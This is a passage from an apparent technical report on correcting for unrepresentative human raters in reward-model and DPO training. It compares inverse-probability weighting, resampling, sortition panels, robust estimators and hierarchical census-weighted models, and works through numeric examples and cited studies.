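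Trimming caps the weights so that a few people with very small selection probabilities don't dominate training. This reduces noise but adds bias. In the invented population, capping the larger weight at twice the smaller one instead of three times raises the share for the longer answer from 50% to 60%, which brings back ten of the 25 points of error. A ratio of three to one hardly needs trimming, but the ratio can be much larger for $p_i/m_i$, since someone who made a single comparison gets 60 times as much weight on it as an equally weighted rater who made 60 gets on each of theirs. After trimming, the developer should recompute the weighted shares on the shared comparisons and check how far they have moved from the probability sample's.

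### Weighting or copying

Instead of multiplying the loss by the weights, a developer can draw raters with probability $p_i$ and then pick one of each drawn rater's comparisons at random. Both procedures have the same average loss, but their training steps differ in noise. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) derives the difference for groups that each make up a share $a_g$ of the population and $f_g$ of the sample. If all groups have gradients of similar size, the average squared step under weighting is about $\sum_g a_g^2/f_g$ times the average under resampling.

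For the invented population this sum is 1.33, a modest penalty. It is 3.8 in one of their own examples, where a group that makes up 60% of the population supplies only 10% of the sample. In a simulation with a single parameter, weighted training started close to the correct answer and jumped to the wrong one within a few steps, while resampled training stayed close to the correct answer.

*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in machine translation when training on a rare language pair alongside a common one. Resampling made training steps less variable and learning faster than upweighting did, but the model also overfit the rare pair sooner. With enough training, both methods reached the same loss on held-out data. The paper suggests starting with heavy resampling and later returning to the data's original proportions. That would be a poor choice here,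 because the last part of training would pull the model back toward the volunteers' preferences.

### Whether the weights survive training

A more basic worry is that weights may stop mattering in large networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, models with very different weights classified about the same proportion of test images as dogs. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to recognize paraphrases.

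Weights matter when a model has to make some errors, because they influence which ones it makes. A large enough network can fit every training example, which leaves no errors to trade off. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical account of this. The shape of the loss also matters. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), the weights keep their influence if the loss falls off slowly, like a power of the margin, but lose it if the loss falls off exponentially. The Bradley–Terry loss, used for both reward models and DPO, falls off exponentially.

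How much the weights affect the trained model depends largely on how many people judge each pair. If 2,000 raters judge the same two answers and disagree, no network can fit every choice. The loss is smallest when the score gap matches the weighted share of raters who prefer each answer, however large the network or long the training. If each pair has only one rater, as in PRISM, a network can memorize every choice, and the weights may gradually lose their effect. A developer who plans to use weights therefore has a good reason to collect several ratings per pair, as Community Alignment did for its fixed prompts.

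Other remedies are less exact. Byrd and Lipton found that stopping training early preserves the effect of the weights, and that penalizing large parameters (L2 regularization) restores some of that effect. But the strength of the weighting then depends on the size of the penalty, which there is no principled way to choose. Byrd and Lipton trained their cat-and-dog networks for 1,000 passes, whereas Sana and colleagues made two passes through their full dataset, so fading is probably a smaller problem in preference training. None of these experiments tested for fading in a reward model.

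### PAIR

In the first of the two closest experiments, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) copied annotators' labels. Their paper, *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, started with 3,000 tweets that many people had labeled for offensive language and hate speech. They used these labels to simulate a population with two equally common types of people, one quicker to take offense than the other. They varied the gap between each type's chance of objecting to a tweet and the original annotators' chance from 5 to 30 percentage points.

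A representative dataset had six labels per tweet from each type of annotator, and an unbalanced one had six from the tolerant type and three from the sensitive type. PAIR weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the annotators. For the unbalanced dataset, this gives tolerant annotators a weight of 0.75 and sensitive annotators a weight of 1.5. PAIR rescales these weights to 1 and 2 and copies labels accordingly, so every label from a sensitive annotator appeared twice. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, another small language model, on each dataset.

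For offensive language, the researchers measured each model's error as the gap between its predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of the original annotators who called it offensive. With the unbalanced data, this error grew as the two types of annotators differed more, and copying brought it down to about the level of the representative data. But the F1 score, which measures yes-or-no accuracy, was about the same for all the datasets.

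A developer could easily miss a similar improvement in a reward model. In the invented population, weighting lowers the estimated share who prefer the friendly answer from 67.5% to 55%. Both are majorities, so a test of which answer most people prefer gives the same result with or without weighting. Tests of a weighted reward model should therefore compare its predicted shares with the probability sample's, instead of counting how often it identifies the majority's choice.

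Results for hate speech were unstable, and copying didn't improve on the unbalanced data. Only 16.7% of the labels in that task were positive, so there was little to copy. When Eckman and colleagues looked only at tweets that 40% to 60% of the original annotators had labeled positive, copying seemed to help for hate speech too. They created each dataset only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

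PAIR addressed an easier problem than Wang, Yang and Kim's method does. Annotators differed only by type, and the researchers knew everyone's type and the population's mix of types. The labels were therefore missing at random by design. The experiment supports using good weights in training, but it doesn't test whether several selection models and a probability sample would produce them.

### Weighting PRISM's raters

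Sana and colleagues used real preferences from 1,394 PRISM raters. They drew a panel of 145 raters with a lottery that organizers use to pick citizens' assemblies, which meets set quotas while making everyone's chance of selection as equal as possible. The panel approximately matched US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They trained one model on only the panel's choices. They trained another on all the raters' choices, weighting each rater by the chance of entering such a panel, so people from groups that are scarce in PRISM counted for more.

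They trained Llama models of up to eight billion parameters with DPO. To evaluate them, they used 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and then ranked the models' answers, five times per question. These are the results for the largest model:

| Comparison | Judgments won by the first model | 95% interval |
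|---|---|---|
| All raters, weighted, against all raters, unweighted | 52.0% | 50.6–53.4% |
| Panel of 145 against all raters, unweighted | 61.8% | 60.2–63.4% |
| Panel of 145 against PRISM's own US sample | 57.6% | 56.1–59.2% |

Weighting helped only slightly. The panel's much larger lead is puzzling because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels their lottery could draw. Training on a typical panel therefore has the same objective as training on the weighted pool. Perhaps this panel was a lucky draw. The intervals wouldn't show that, since they reflect variation in the judgments and not in the choice of panel.

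The panel's model also repeated its training data more. All models received 3,538 updates, which meant two passes through the 57,750 pairs in the full dataset but about 20 through the panel's 5,737. The researchers also tried cutting the panel's training to 2,200 updates, still about 12 passes, so that its parameters had changed by about as much as the others'. The order of the models stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little. A model trained on 145 raters drawn without quotas would help separate the effect of balance from that of repetition, but it wasn't among the five models they compared.

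The panel's members resembled Americans in their recorded characteristics, but only 56 of the 145 were in the US part of PRISM. The rest were recruited elsewhere, including 27 in Britain. The automated judge may also be biased, although Sana and colleagues found that its rankings were fairly consistent and only mildly favored longer answers. The principles describe what people say a chatbot should do, which may differ from the answers they would choose.

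The weights depend only on demographic traits, so they are valid only if preferences are missing at random given those traits. The study used neither a probability sample nor a model in which volunteering depends on the preference itself.

The conference version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The panel still gives the best result on PRISM. Weighting all raters is more competitive when training only on a panel would discard a lot of better data.

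### Weighting responses instead of people

People mostly react to responses they feel strongly about. To correct for this, *CausalRM* estimates the probability that a user gives feedback on a response and uses it to reweight the reward model's training examples. This is the closest published work to inverse-probability weighting in reward training, but it estimates a propensity for each response, whereas the method of Wang, Yang and Kim estimates one for each person.

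In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026; a different team despite the names) study actions such as copying an answer. They assume that users copy an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act. A user might therefore like an answer but see no need to copy it. Their method jointly estimates the probability that a user likes an answer and the probability that the user is inclined to act. They prove that the method is unbiased if it sorts the uncopied answers correctly.

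Data on what users copy may not be enough to tell how many users like an answer. If 20% of users copy an answer, it could be that 40% like it and half of those copy it, or that 80% like it and a quarter of those copy it. The experiments hid labels from three existing datasets according to rules the researchers chose, so they don't show which explanation would be right for real users. Asking a random sample of users whether they liked the answer would distinguish the two.

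Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, pair a small set of human choices with a large set labeled by an AI judge. They compute the DPO loss on the AI labels, then subtract an estimate of its bias:

$$\hat{L} = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left\{\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\right\}.$$

The weights $w_i$ adjust for differences in the kinds of responses the two sets contain. The design resembles combining a large volunteer sample with a small probability sample, but it corrects the labels and treats the human set as the truth. It also requires the AI judge to label every pair the humans judged. Volunteers could replace the AI judge only on comparisons that both they and the probability sample judged.

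### What one reward model represents when users disagree

Even with perfect weights, the reward model has to summarize conflicting preferences in a single score per response, and that score isn't the response's average value to users.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that with plenty of data, DPO effectively ranks responses by their Borda count, and that the same holds for a reward model. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the probability that a random user prefers it to another response drawn from the ones in the dataset. They give an example with three equally common types of user and summaries of three lengths, where the numbers are how much each type values each summary:

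| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Chance of beating each other length | 49.7% or 50% | 50.3% | 49.7% or 50% |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count, because two of the three types mildly prefer it whichever alternative it is compared with. The strong preferences of the first two types have little effect on the count, since someone who already picks an answer 95% of the time can't pick it much more often.

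The ranking also depends on which responses the developer generates. In another of their examples, two types of user disagree about the best of three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first, even with unlimited data. Weighting raters can't prevent this because it doesn't change the responses they compare.

Training the language model on the scores then exaggerates small majorities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if slightly more than half of people prefer one of two answers, reward training with no penalty for changing the model makes it give that answer every time. With the usual penalty, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $e^{\text{gap}/\tau}$. Suppose the model starts out giving friendly and matter-of-fact answers equally often, and $\tau = 0.1$, the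 value Sana and colleagues used. Training on the unweighted gap of 0.73 would make 99.9% of its answers friendly. The corrected gap of 0.20 would still make 88% friendly, although only 55% of users prefer friendly answers.

Sampling error grows in the same way. If a true 50% is measured as 53.1% in a probability sample of 1,000 people, which is at the edge of the margin of error, the model would give the favored answer 78% of the time. A higher $\tau$ reduces both effects but also weakens everything else the model learns from preferences.

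Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much average value such methods can lose in the worst case. Part of the loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. If users would choose an answer worth 1 to them over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, then for any training method there is some population in which it achieves no more than about 39% of the best possible average. As choices become more decisive, the worst case for standard reward training is at least about twice as bad as the best method's, and far worse when the model must also stay close to its starting point.

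Nash learning does best by this measure. It looks for a model that no rival would beat in a majority of answer comparisons. These guarantees are for the least favorable population and don't measure how much real users lose, which could be very little.

### Keeping several reward functions

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons. But a developer who weights raters already knows who made each comparison, and knowing which pairs of comparisons come from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. An exact loss exists if every type of user judges every pair of responses, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. The developer can instead train a separate reward model for each person or type, which requires more training and storage.

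The developer could then average the personal scores with the weights $p_i$. Even this average would depend on the size of each person's score gap as well as on how many people hold each view. Someone who picks the longer answer 95% of the time has a score gap of 2.94, and someone who picks the shorter one 60% of the time has a gap of 0.41 the other way. With equal weights, one user like the first would outweigh seven like the second, whether the first cares more or only answers more consistently.

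Two other proposals keep the disagreement instead of averaging it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a collection of reward functions without knowing which annotator made each comparison. For any two responses, the share of functions that score the first higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, builds compact personal reward models and uses them as a jury.

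The reward functions and the jury both still need representative raters. If 75% of volunteers prefer longer answers, about 75% of the reward functions will too, and a jury modeled on those volunteers will have the same majority. A developer could use the weighted share of 50% as the target for the reward functions, or pick jurors with probability $p_i$. Kim and colleagues try to make the model give each answer in proportion to the share of people who rank it first. This works only approximately, because different mixes of rankings can produce identical pairwise results.

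## Judging the correction against simpler methods

Training turns small errors in the weighted shares into large differences in what a model writes, so a developer should have someone review the weights before using them. This review assumes that a crossover test has already shown that both samples measure the same preference. It starts with the easiest checks, and each has a result that should stop the correction. The thresholds are untested suggestions.

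### Balance and extreme weights

The reviewer first compares the weighted raters with the register. Wang and colleagues constrain selection probabilities instead of covariates, so their basic weights can fail to match the register's totals, and a mismatch can reveal a poor correction. In the population where only frequency of use affects volunteering, occasional users volunteer with probability 0.1 and frequent users with probability 0.12. If an analyst uses only the preference-only candidate, frequent users receive 54.4% of the total weight. They make up 50% of the register and 54.5% of the unweighted raters, so the weights have corrected almost nothing.

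The extended version of the method forces the covariate averages to match, so the reviewer should check combinations that the analyst did not constrain, such as young frequent users. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, note that weighting 2016 US election polls on race, region and education separately was not enough, because the combination of the three also mattered.

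The correction should stop if a mismatch is larger than chance would produce, if some group of users has no raters, or if no positive weights satisfy the constraints. A good match is only weak evidence that the estimate is right. In the main example, weighting on frequency of use alone matched the register perfectly but still gave 74.2% instead of 50%.

The reviewer should next check the largest weights. In the main example the largest is 0.001, only twice the average. But a rater with an estimated selection probability of 0.001 would represent about 1,000 of the 10,000 users, so that rater's choice alone could move a share by ten percentage points. The reviewer should recompute the results without each of the most heavily weighted raters in turn. If leaving out one rater changes a share by more than its margin of error, the weights aren't usable.

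### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The usual summary is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in B} p_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i \in B} p_i^2}.$$

In the main example, 1,500 raters each have a weight of 0.00033 and 500 each have a weight of 0.001. The weights sum to 1 and their squares sum to 0.00067, so the effective sample size is 1,500 out of 2,000. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide from the archive of R software, gives an equivalent formula, the number of people divided by one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights. Here that is 2,000/1.33.

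*A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* points out that the statistician Leslie Kish derived the formula for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency. The formula also ignores any error in the targets. In the main example, an effective size of 1,500 implies a margin of error of 2.5 points for both comparisons. The real margins are 3.1 points for length and 2.7 for friendliness, because the target comes from only 1,000 random users.

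A reasonable rule is to stop when the margin of error is wider than the change from weighting. Weighting moves the friendly answer's share from 67.5% to 55%, a change of 12.5 points, so a margin of 2.7 points is acceptable. If the effective sample size were 50, the margin would be nearly 14 points, and the analyst could hardly tell whether the weighting had any effect.

### Why the raters are the sample

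A dataset of 52,000 comparisons may come from only 2,000 people. Someone who likes long answers will pick them repeatedly, so that person's twenty-sixth choice adds much less information than a new person's first. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula for raters who share working conditions also applies to the choices of a single rater. With 26 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.1 between any two choices by the same rater, the variance of the pooled average is 1 + 25 × 0.1, or 3.5, times what it would be if all the choices were independent. The margin of error is therefore almost twice as wide, and the 52,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 14,900 independent ones.

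The value of 0.1 is an assumption. In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, Kalton, Brick and Lê warn against automatically carrying such figures over from one survey to another, and a developer can easily estimate its own. Suppose raters pick the longer answer half the time on average. If their choices were independent, the share of longer answers each rater picks over 26 comparisons would have a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points across raters. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 18.3 points.

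Some evidence suggests that differences between people affect preferences at least as much as differences between items. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers chose between a reasoning model's story and another model's. In 12 of 18 combinations of models and criteria, differences between readers explained more of the variation in choices than differences between pairs of stories. When the researchers resampled the pairs, 10 of the 18 results were significant, but they consider this test too lenient because it ignores that each reader judged several pairs.

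People who submit many ratings can also dominate a pooled average. In their study of inconsistent scores, Ghafouri and colleagues checked for this by averaging within each person first and then across people. The results changed by less than one point per category, so the most active raters had little effect on the study's averages. They could have a larger effect in a labeling company's data.

A few dozen contractors are too few for the method. Suppose 40 of them make 1,000 comparisons each, and choices by the same contractor have a correlation of 0.1. Their 40,000 choices are then only as informative as about 396 independent ones, and the margin of error is 4.9 points instead of the 0.5 it would be if all the choices were independent. More comparisons from the same 40 contractors could not raise the equivalent number of independent choices above 40/0.1, or 400.

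The theory also fails with so few raters. Wang and colleagues' variance formula assumes that the probability sample is much smaller than the pool of raters, but here there are 1,000 random users and only 40 raters. Their three candidate models also have nine unknowns in total, far too many to estimate well from 40 people. These problems are reason enough for a reviewer to stop here, whatever the other checks show.

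A large pool can have a similar problem if people join in groups. Most of these methods assume that people participate independently, according to Chrostowski and colleagues. If a vendor hires whole offices at a time, the number of offices may matter more than the number of raters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, recommends reporting the number of groups, their sizes and whether a few of them dominate the result. *Wild Bootstrap for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (2021) cites economics studies with only 11 to 30 groups, a range that includes a company with a dozen vendors, and cautions that methods designed for many groups may be unreliable there.

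### Resampling people

The bootstrap can account for all of this if it resamples people instead of comparisons. In each round, the analyst draws 2,000 raters from the pool with replacement and includes all of a rater's comparisons each time that rater is drawn. If raters joined in groups, the analyst draws whole groups instead. The analyst also resamples the probability sample according to its original design. The analyst then refits every candidate and the outcome model, recomputes the weights and estimates the shares again. After perhaps 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates gives the interval.

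Chrostowski and colleagues' R package resamples the two samples separately in this way, though for methods that assume preferences are missing at random. Both samples need to be resampled because resampling only the raters would treat the probability sample's share for length as exact, which would reduce the margin for the friendly answer from 2.7 points to 2.2.

Training a reward model 1,000 times would cost too much, so a developer could run the full bootstrap on the weighted shares and retrain on perhaps ten of the resamples. If the ten models often disagree about which kind of answer to favor, the data aren't enough to justify relying on a single model.

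### Held-out comparisons and dropped candidates

The most convincing check uses shared comparisons that the analyst did not use to compute the weights. In the main example, chance would produce a gap of more than 3.5 points between the weighted raters and the random sample about one time in twenty. When friendliness itself drove volunteering, the gap was 19 points.

With several held-out comparisons, the reviewer can estimate the typical bias by averaging the squared gaps, subtracting the part due to chance, and taking the square root. If the typical gap is 5 points and its standard error is 1.8, the typical bias is about $\sqrt{25 - 3.2}$, or 4.7 points. The developer should stop using the correction if the typical bias is more than they can tolerate, or if weighting the raters doesn't bring them closer to the random sample.

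The reviewer then drops each candidate model in turn. With a preference-only and a frequency-only candidate, the main example gives these results:

| Candidates | Share for the longer answer | Share for the friendly answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 55% |
| Preference only | 50% | 55% |
| Frequency only | 74.2% | 67.1% |

The whole correction depends on one candidate selection model. Only this candidate accounts for what actually drove people to volunteer, so the dependence isn't a fault in itself, but the developer needs evidence for the candidate from outside the model. Here the random sample's answers on length provide that evidence by ruling out the figure of 74.2%. The developer should stop the correction if dropping a candidate changes a result by more than its margin of error and no held-out comparison shows which version is right.

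### Selection that no candidate captures

Some preference that nobody thought to measure may still affect who volunteers. A reviewer can ask how strong its effect would have to be to change a decision. Suppose that, among people who made the same choice on length, those who prefer the friendly answer are $r$ times as likely to volunteer as the others. If a share $s$ of the raters in one of these groups prefers the friendly answer, the true share among users is

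$$\frac{s}{s + r(1-s)}.$$

In the main example, 80% of the raters who chose the longer answer and 30% of those who chose the shorter one prefer the friendly answer. Averaging the two corrected shares gives:

| Relative chance of volunteering, $r$ | Users who prefer the friendly answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% |
| 1.25 | 50.9% |
| 1.5 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 42.2% |
| 3 | 34.8% |

A ratio of about 1.3 is enough to reverse the majority. The ratio for length was three, so nobody could confidently rule out 1.3 for friendliness. Held-out comparisons help set a realistic range, because the developer can calculate the ratio for each one using the random sample's answers. If the ratios found there would overturn a conclusion about an unshared comparison, the developer shouldn't rely on that conclusion.

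Hartman and Huang offer a more general calculation. Let $w$ be the weights, scaled to average one. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from errors in the actual ones, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between those errors and people's answers. Then

$$\text{bias} = \rho\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(y)\,\operatorname{var}(w)\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}.$$

The analyst can compute both variances but has to guess the other two quantities. A "robustness value" reduces this guesswork to one number, the level that $R^2$ and $\rho^2$ would both have to reach to change a conclusion. In the main example, the robustness value is 0.17 for the conclusion that a majority prefers the friendly answer.

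They illustrate this with two polls from October 2020. After weighting, Joe Biden led by 4.57 points in Michigan, with a robustness value of 0.11, and trailed by 0.37 points in North Carolina, with a value of 0.01. To judge whether such values are large, they leave out each known trait in turn and see how much the weights and results change. A missing trait would need more than twice the influence of party identification to erase Biden's lead in Michigan, but only about 30% of that influence to erase his deficit in North Carolina. They set no cutoff, because every measured trait might be a poor guide to the missing one.

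Their caution is justified in the example where friendliness drove volunteering. The true share of users who prefer the friendly answer there is 55%, but the weighted share was 74.3%. The false conclusion that at least 60% prefer it has a robustness value of 0.73, which makes it look very safe. The value is high partly because the formula multiplies the bias by the variation in the weights, and these weights hardly vary. Weights that correct almost nothing can therefore make a conclusion look especially robust. A reviewer should trust the held-out comparisons more than this number.

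The method is more informative when developers have recorded a trait for the raters but lack a population figure for it. The analyst can try a range of population figures and recompute the weights for each. In the Michigan poll, 67% of respondents were following the election very closely. Hartman and Huang varied the assumed share among voters from 0% to 100%, and Biden's lead barely changed. A developer could likewise vary the assumed share of users who have worked for other AI companies.

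### The probability sample alone, or weights from covariates

Even if the weights pass every check, a simpler method may do as well. The random sample alone can estimate an overall share on any comparison it has answered. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a method that added thousands of volunteers did only slightly better than a regression that ignored them. A developer could even train on the random sample. A thousand people who each judge 30 comparisons supply 30,000 choices, about five times as many as the 145 PRISM raters whose choices trained the best-performing model. Relying on the random sample alone fails if people who refuse the survey have different preferences from those who answer, and it gives imprecise results for small groups and rare topics.

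Weighting on covariates asks less of the developer, because nobody outside the pool of raters has to judge anything. Eckman and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Use social science research to find traits that affect both who becomes an annotator and how they label.
2. Record those traits for annotators and get population figures from a census or a high-quality survey.
3. Compute weights that match the annotators to the population.
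4. Use the weights in training.

The first step is the hardest because nobody has established which traits predict both who volunteers to rate chatbots and what those raters prefer. The method fails without any visible sign when the preference itself affects who volunteers.

### Doubly and multiply robust estimators

In November 2026, Leedy and Kim published a doubly robust estimator, which gives the right answer in large samples if either the selection model or the outcome model is correct. It requires a probability sample that records covariates, but only the volunteers have to state their preferences, so one survey could serve every comparison in a dataset.

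They first estimate each volunteer's selection probability $\pi_i$ from covariates. They then look for weights that match two totals estimated from the probability sample. In the version that uses empirical likelihood, these are

$$\sum_{i \in B} w_i x_i = \sum_{i \in A} d_i x_i, \qquad \sum_{i \in B} w_i \pi_i = \sum_{i \in A} d_i \pi_i.$$

The first condition protects the estimate when the selection model is wrong but preferences are linear in the covariates. The second is much like the bias-calibration constraint for a single candidate.

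In the simulations, 1,000 volunteers reported an outcome and 500 randomly chosen people reported only covariates. The volunteers' raw average was too low by 0.21 to 0.73, depending on the setting, while the doubly robust estimate was off by at most 0.014 on average in any setting. Its typical error was about the same as if the 500 random people had reported the outcome themselves. But in the setting where the outcome has a straight-line relationship with the covariates, the covariates explain eight ninths of its variation. Age and frequency of use surely explain far less of the variation in what people want from a chatbot.

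The estimator also requires knowing each volunteer's chance of entering the probability sample, which is easy to work out for a simple draw from an account list but can be hard for a panel with a complex design. When Leedy and Kim applied the estimator to the arts survey, the calculation failed to converge in about 2.5% of runs, which they left out of the results.

They also propose a test of the selection model. It checks whether the multipliers are near the limits they reach when that model is correct, which are zero for the covariates and one for the selection probability. They have not yet worked out how far chance alone can move the multipliers from these limits. Even a finished test would miss the most worrying problem for preference data, selection that depends on the preference itself, because it only checks how selection depends on the covariates. In the main example, a covariates-only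 model correctly estimates how often occasional and frequent users volunteer, so its multipliers are exactly zero and one, yet its estimate of 74.2% is still wrong.

A similar check seems possible for the weights of Wang and colleagues, because the product of a correct candidate's multiplier and its average probability should be close to one. The product is exactly one in the main example, but only 0.04 if the analyst uses the preference-only candidate alone when only frequency of use matters. This check can detect selection on the preference because people in the random sample have stated their preferences, but it needs a theory of how much the product varies by chance.

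Multiply robust estimators can use several outcome models and several selection models. Haziza and Chen (2022), in *A general multiply robust framework for combining probability and non-probability samples*, fit each model separately. They then use regression to combine the outcome models' predictions into one score and the selection probabilities into another, and use both scores in the final estimate. Chen and Haziza (2023), in *General purpose multiply robust data integration procedures for handling nonprobability samples*, report that the estimate remains correct in large samples even if only one of the models is right.

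In their simulations with 500 people in each sample, the volunteers' raw average was 9.4% too high. A doubly robust estimate with two wrong models was still 4.6% too high. The bias fell to 0.7% with two selection models, one of them correct, and a wrong outcome model. Adding a correct outcome model practically removed it. Bootstrap intervals for the average contained the true value in 95.3% to 96.4% of runs. But each multiply robust estimate included at least one correct model, so these results don't show how well the approach works when every model is wrong.

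The choice between multiply robust estimators and Wang and colleagues' method depends on which assumptions are easier to defend. Multiply robust estimators need only one correct model, of either selection or the outcome, but they assume that preferences are missing at random. Wang and colleagues' method drops that assumption but needs a correct outcome model, at least one correct selection model, and randomly sampled users who have answered the question.

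### Hierarchical models with census weights

Weights become unstable when a group has few raters. A hierarchical model estimates how each group differs from the overall preference and pulls the estimates for small or noisy groups toward the average. It then combines the group estimates in proportion to each group's share of the population.

The largest published example for chatbots is HUMAINE, by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific. Each participant chose a topic, held the same conversation with two anonymous models at once, and then picked a winner or a tie on five dimensions. The study covered 28 models, since superseded. For a rater comparing models $i$ and $j$, the advantage of the first is

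$$(\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(u_i - u_j),$$

where $\theta$ is a model's overall appeal and $u$ is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers averaged the adjustments using census figures to get a score for each model.

Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and older. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish many of the lower-ranked models.

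HUMAINE largely avoids the problem of a few people supplying many of the ratings, because its 119,890 judgments on five dimensions come from about one conversation per person. But every participant had joined Prolific, and census weights on three traits don't correct for other reasons people sign up. The model adds a separate adjustment for each trait, so it can't represent a preference found only among, say, young conservatives. Census weights could also give older people too much influence over a product for current users, because chatbot users are younger than the public and Petrova and colleagues found the most disagreement by age.

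All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. The company sells access to recruited participants, so it benefits from the paper's argument that self-selected voters on public arenas are unrepresentative. The argument may well be right, and the researchers have published their data so others can check the analysis.

### Which method suits which data

| What the developer has | Method to try first | How it is most likely to fail |
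|---|---|---|
| Random users' answers to every comparison that matters | Probability sample alone | People who refuse the survey have different preferences |
| A few dozen raters, however many comparisons they made | Probability sample alone, after a new survey | The survey covers too few comparisons |
| Many raters and population figures for a few traits | Covariate weighting | Preferences affect who volunteers |
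| Many raters in some groups and few in others, with population figures for each group | Hierarchical model with census weights | Volunteers differ from the rest of their group, or the census doesn't describe the users |
| Many raters and a random sample with detailed covariates but no preferences | Doubly robust calibration | Preferences affect who volunteers, or both models are wrong |
| The same data and several plausible models of each kind | Multiply robust estimator | Preferences affect who volunteers, or every model is wrong |
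| Many identifiable raters, a register, and random users who answered the shared comparisons | Several selection models with empirical likelihood | Volunteering depends on tastes that the shared comparisons miss |
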